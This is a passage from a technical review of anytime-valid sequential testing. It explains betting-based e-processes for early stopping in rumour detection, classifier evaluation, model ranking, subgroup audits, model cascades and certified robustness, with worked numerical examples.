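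### Where early stopping paid

The uses differ in what waiting costs, what a check costs and how a decision at a fixed point performs.

| Use | Cost of waiting | Cost of checking | Decision at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | More people see false stories | Almost nothing | 90.0% accuracy on whole stories, 84.1% after five reposts |
| Generated video | Small for stored clips, larger for live video | About 33 milliseconds per chunk | One chunk is as informative as the whole clip when clips have equal lengths |
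| Watermarked text | None for a finished text | Almost nothing | Most powerful choice for a finished text |
| Reasoning | Tokens and time | 45–85% more tokens over a full run | Within two points of the stopping rule at 70% of the computation |

Early decisions helped most clearly with rumours, because each repost provides strong evidence, checking it takes almost no compute, and the harm grows while the platform waits. Reasoning models are close to the opposite case, because the checks take a lot of compute and full runs are far more accurate than early answers. Monitors for AI agents fall in between, since scoring each step with a verifier takes some compute, but stopping a run that will fail avoids all its remaining steps.

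However, an early decision does not always require a stopping rule. As the previous section noted, waiting gained nothing in the video experiment once the clips had equal lengths. A detector that always decides after the first chunk would be as good as one that waits, and would judge real clips as quickly as generated ones. On Weibo, the sequential network by Toma and Huleihel reached 84.1% accuracy after five reposts and 86.2% at the end, so deciding on every story after five reposts would lose only 2.1 percentage points.

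A stopping rule helps when some streams become clear much sooner than others and the score shows which ones. In the reasoning experiments, the fixed cut-off and the e-process used the same models on the same problems, so the difference in accuracy measures this benefit directly. Adapting to each problem raised accuracy by 7.6 points at 30% of the computation and by 1.8 points at 70%. The rumour studies lack such a comparison. QuickStop and the system by Zhou and colleagues were compared with different classifiers at fixed checkpoints, so part of their advantage may come from better classification rather than better timing. Running QuickStop's model with a fixed deadline of 15 reposts would separate the two effects, and the necessary Weibo data already exist.

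## Deciding when a classifier has been tested enough

Rumour detectors and reasoning monitors decide when to stop reading one stream. An evaluator deciding whether a classifier is good enough to deploy works on the test clock, which advances with each labelled example. Unlike a post or video frame, each example shows only whether the classifier was right or wrong, so she can build an exact e-process without estimating any likelihood.

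### Betting on a classifier's accuracy

Suppose the evaluator will deploy a classifier only if its accuracy is above 90%. The null is that its accuracy is at most 90%, so a false alarm here means approving a classifier that isn't good enough. She draws examples at random from the population that the classifier will face and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each example, she chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/0.9 = 1.11, using only the earlier results. With x = 1 for a right answer and x = 0 for a wrong one, her wealth is multiplied by

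$$1+\lambda\,(x-0.9)$$

If the true accuracy is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(p − 0.9). This is at most 1 for every accuracy in the null, so the same bet is valid for the whole null. If she approves the classifier when her wealth reaches 1/α, then by Ville's inequality the chance of ever approving a bad one is at most α.

The stake affects only the speed of the test. The average log growth per example is highest at

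$$\lambda^*=\frac{p-0.9}{0.9\times0.1}$$

If the true accuracy is 96%, the best stake is 2/3. A right answer then multiplies her wealth by 1.067 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4, so one wrong answer cancels the gains from about 14 right ones. The log of her wealth grows by 0.96 × 0.0645 − 0.04 × 0.916 = 0.0253 per example on average. The log has to reach log 20 = 3.0, which takes about 118 examples. A fixed test with 95% power needs about 185, by the same formula that gave 27 items in the running example.

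Test lengths vary widely around the average. A calculation over all possible sequences shows that 54% of tests end within 93 examples, but only 86% end by example 185, where the fixed test has 95% power. The other 14% can continue past that point.

### When the best stake is unknown

The evaluator would not need the test if she knew the accuracy was 96%. The table shows how many examples the test takes on average for three fixed stakes and for a bettor who spreads her starting money evenly over all stakes from 0 to 1.11.

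| Stake | Right answer | Wrong answer | Examples if accuracy is 96% | Examples if accuracy is 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | × 1.033 | × 0.7 | 174 | 542 |
| 2/3 | × 1.067 | × 0.4 | 118 | wealth shrinks |
| 1 | × 1.1 | × 0.1 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |
| Spread over all stakes | varies | varies | about 130 | about 700 |

Here, an evaluator who doesn't know the best stake needs about 12 more examples at an accuracy of 96% and about 160 more at 93%. Guessing the stake wrong can add many more. With a stake of 2/3 and a true accuracy of 93%, about a third of tests never reach 20, however many examples the evaluator labels.

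She can also learn the stake as she goes. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use the stake that would have earned the most on the earlier examples, with a penalty on large stakes. They prove that the log of the final wealth is at most 16 log(1 + V) below that of the best fixed stake, chosen in hindsight with the same penalty, where V is the sum of the squared payoffs. This shortfall grows much more slowly than the winnings, so it becomes negligible in a very long test. But with V = 100 the bound is about 74, while the log of the wealth has to reach only 3. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating how large an ordinary test must be, and the evidence that the rule works well in such tests comes from experiments.

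### Comparing models on the same questions

When evaluators compare two models, it helps to give both the same questions. Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 75%. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to rank them, so the evaluator bets only on the rest, against the null hypothesis that A is right on at most half of them. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on 35% of questions and A is right on 57% of those, so the test needs about 840 questions. If they have the same accuracies but mostly fail on the same hard questions, they might disagree on only 9%, with A right on 78% of those, and the test would need about 200.

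*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a larger reduction in test examples for two settings of one language model on GSM8K maths problems. A paired comparison distinguished the settings after 935 examples, whereas bounding each setting's error rate separately until the bounds no longer overlapped would take about 21,273.

Kuang and Xia extend pairing to the problem of finding the best K of M models. Their method, PACE, gives every possible set of K models its own e-process, whose null is that this set is the best. With 15 models and K = 5, there are 3,003 sets. If a model outside a set seems better than one inside it on the scores so far, PACE bets that the outside model will score higher on the next question. It rejects a set when the wealth of that set's e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, and stops when one set remains. PACE can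 return a wrong answer only if it has rejected the true set, so the threshold needs no correction for the number of sets.

It also makes fewer model calls by skipping models whose membership is no longer in doubt, though it still sends some questions to every model to update its estimates.

Kuang and Xia tested PACE on the recorded answers of 15 models from a public leaderboard, repeating each experiment 100 times with a 5% error limit. On GSM8K, PACE found the top five after 330 questions on average, while RankCS, an earlier anytime-valid method, needed 618. PACE's selective version needed 1,576 calls, compared with 4,950 for sending all 330 questions to all 15 models. The 15 models were spread evenly over a ranking of 395, so most were far apart.

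Near-ties take many more calls to resolve. In a simulation with 12 models, where the third and fourth differed by half a percentage point, the selective version needed 182,667 calls on average to find the top three. Deciding whether the clearly best model belonged to the top three took only 460 calls, because that answer doesn't depend on how the third and fourth compare. An evaluator who has to judge one new model should therefore test that model's place directly, without ranking the others.

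### Auditing for a failing subgroup

An average can also hide a group of cases on which a system does badly. Auditors look for such groups by choosing each case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* gives a betting test for such audits, with the null hypothesis that the system reaches a target accuracy on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor may choose any such subgroup, draw a case from it and bet that the system will answer wrongly.

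For example, if the target accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 70%, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and a right one by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Three wrong answers in a row raise it from 1 to 27, enough to reject the null at 5%. The auditor chooses each subgroup before seeing the next answer, and under the null no subgroup has an expected multiplier above 1. The error guarantee therefore holds even if the auditor can't explain how they chose the cases.

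An auditor can stop early to fail a system but not to pass it. To pass a system, the auditor has to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that their search will reach a failing subgroup within a budget of m cases and stay on it. The paper proves that before case m, no valid test can reject this null more often than its permitted error rate, because the search might still succeed on the next case. A pass also depends on how good the search is. In simulations with a weakness built into chemistry questions, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed it and passed the system. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the system after 15 to 25 cases.

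The paper also reports an audit of a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the audit's target of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to sample mostly from the weak ones. The most powerful of the four e-processes tested updated its estimate of the likely failure rate during the audit and combined results from several starting points, so the auditor's early exploration weakened its evidence less.

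### Tuning a cheap model in front of an expensive one

Some databases let users filter records with a plain-language question, such as "Is this summary accurate?" To save money, a cheap model scores every record, and the system accepts those with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to an expensive model. Setting the two thresholds requires a labelled sample, and each label requires a call to the expensive model. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) collects labels in batches and stops when the next batch would cost more than it is likely to save.

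Their rule compares two quantities. Let N be the number of records, n the number labelled so far and B the batch size. Let r be the share of records that the current thresholds send to the expensive model, and let Δr be the most that this share could plausibly fall with more labels. The system buys another batch only if

$$\frac{B}{2n}\,\Delta r\,(N-n)\;>\;B\,(1-r)$$

The left side is the expected saving on the remaining records, and the right side is the cost of labelling records that the cheap model could otherwise have decided. For 10,000 records, batches of 100, r = 40% and Δr = 10 percentage points, the saving after 500 labels is 95 calls and the cost is 60, so the system keeps buying labels. After 1,000 labels the saving is 45 calls, so the system stops. Because its tests are anytime-valid, the system can minimise cost in this way and still keep an error guarantee.

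Marchant and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of 42 benchmarks. The user asks for at least 95% precision and 95% recall, with at most a 5% chance of missing either target. Precision is the share of accepted records that the expensive model would also accept, and recall is the share of records the expensive model would accept that the filter keeps. LOTUS, an existing system, missed a target more than 5% of the time on 90.5% of the benchmarks. ScaleDoc, which guarantees a combined score instead, failed to meet its guarantee on 64.3%. ACTIS and a competing system, BARGAIN, had no clear violations.

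ACTIS cost no more than BARGAIN on 39 of the 42 benchmarks. The largest saving was on a set of 50,000 images, 0.1% of which matched the query. ACTIS sent 19.6% of the images to the expensive model, while BARGAIN sent all of them.

These savings rely on a test that is only approximately valid. When matches are rare, ACTIS samples likely matches more often and gives the other records more weight. An exact betting test must allow for the largest possible weight, so its bets are small and evidence builds up slowly. The default version therefore uses a normal approximation, with added checks against stopping too early because of chance results. Without those checks, it broke its guarantee in 3.6% of the test settings, with failure rates of up to 23% where 5% was allowed. The exact betting version, which samples uniformly, never clearly violated its guarantee, but it sent more records to the expensive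 model than the default did on nine of eleven representative benchmarks. On the 50,000 images, it saved nothing.

### Certifying robustness with fewer model calls

Betting tests are best suited to cases where the evaluator can generate as many independent examples as she needs, such as *randomised smoothing*. This method protects an image classifier against small malicious changes by classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no change smaller than a certain radius can alter it. For a radius equal to the standard deviation of the noise, more than 84.1% of noisy copies must receive the same class. Certifying an image at that radius therefore means testing whether the true rate is above 84.1%, and the trials are independent because each copy gets new random noise.

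The usual method fixes the number of copies in advance. *RRISE* (2026) puts this number at up to 100,000 per image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Many images need far fewer copies. With a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and the best stake, an image needs about 52 calls if its copies receive the same class 99% of the time, and about 25,000 if they do so 85% of the time.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compared betting with a scheme from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) that samples in a few planned stages. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, betting cut the average number of noisy copies from 1,976 to 531 at a radius of 0.5 and from 4,623 to 2,130 at a radius of 2.

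Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, also address the unknown stake. Before any noisy copy arrives, a small model predicts from the image how the e-process should spread its bets. A bad prediction slows the test but doesn't invalidate it, because the prediction doesn't use the copies that the test counts. They report a 20-fold reduction in samples compared with traditional methods. Much of that reduction probably comes from abandoning a fixed sample size, since the staged scheme already needed only a few thousand copies per image. Their method can also use more classifier calls on images where a mistake would matter more.

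### When the benchmark has a fixed size

Early stopping is pointless on an ordinary benchmark, which has a fixed number of questions and an answer key, if the model is cheap to run. If the model is expensive to run and the evaluator knows the maximum number of questions, a group sequential test is enough to reduce how many are used.

For the uses above, however, the burden is clinicians' time, calls to an expensive model or running 15 models on every question. *CELEUS*, another e-process method for evaluating language models, reduces this burden by choosing informative questions and using an estimate that takes fewer resources for the rest. Its confidence intervals stay valid while the evaluator watches them to decide when to stop.

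A fixed benchmark can also be too small to answer the evaluator's question. Kuang and Xia ran PACE on the 20 best models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions. The fifth model led the sixth by six questions. PACE draws questions at random with replacement, and it needed 2.14 million draws on average to find the top five, equivalent to more than 200 passes through the benchmark. Asking each question once would have settled which model scores higher on HellaSwag. But if the evaluator wants to know which model would do better on new questions of the same kind, a lead of six in 10,000 is hardly any evidence, and the benchmark has too few questions to settle it. Kuang and Xia prove that if models tie exactly at the cutoff, any method with a 5% error limit for all untied cases must run forever at least 90% of the time.

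If the e-process is still undecided at the end of the benchmark, the evaluator can write new questions and continue from her current wealth. In the worked case, her wealth is 8 after the last question and must grow by a factor of 2.5 to reach 20, which would take about 36 more questions at an accuracy of 96%.
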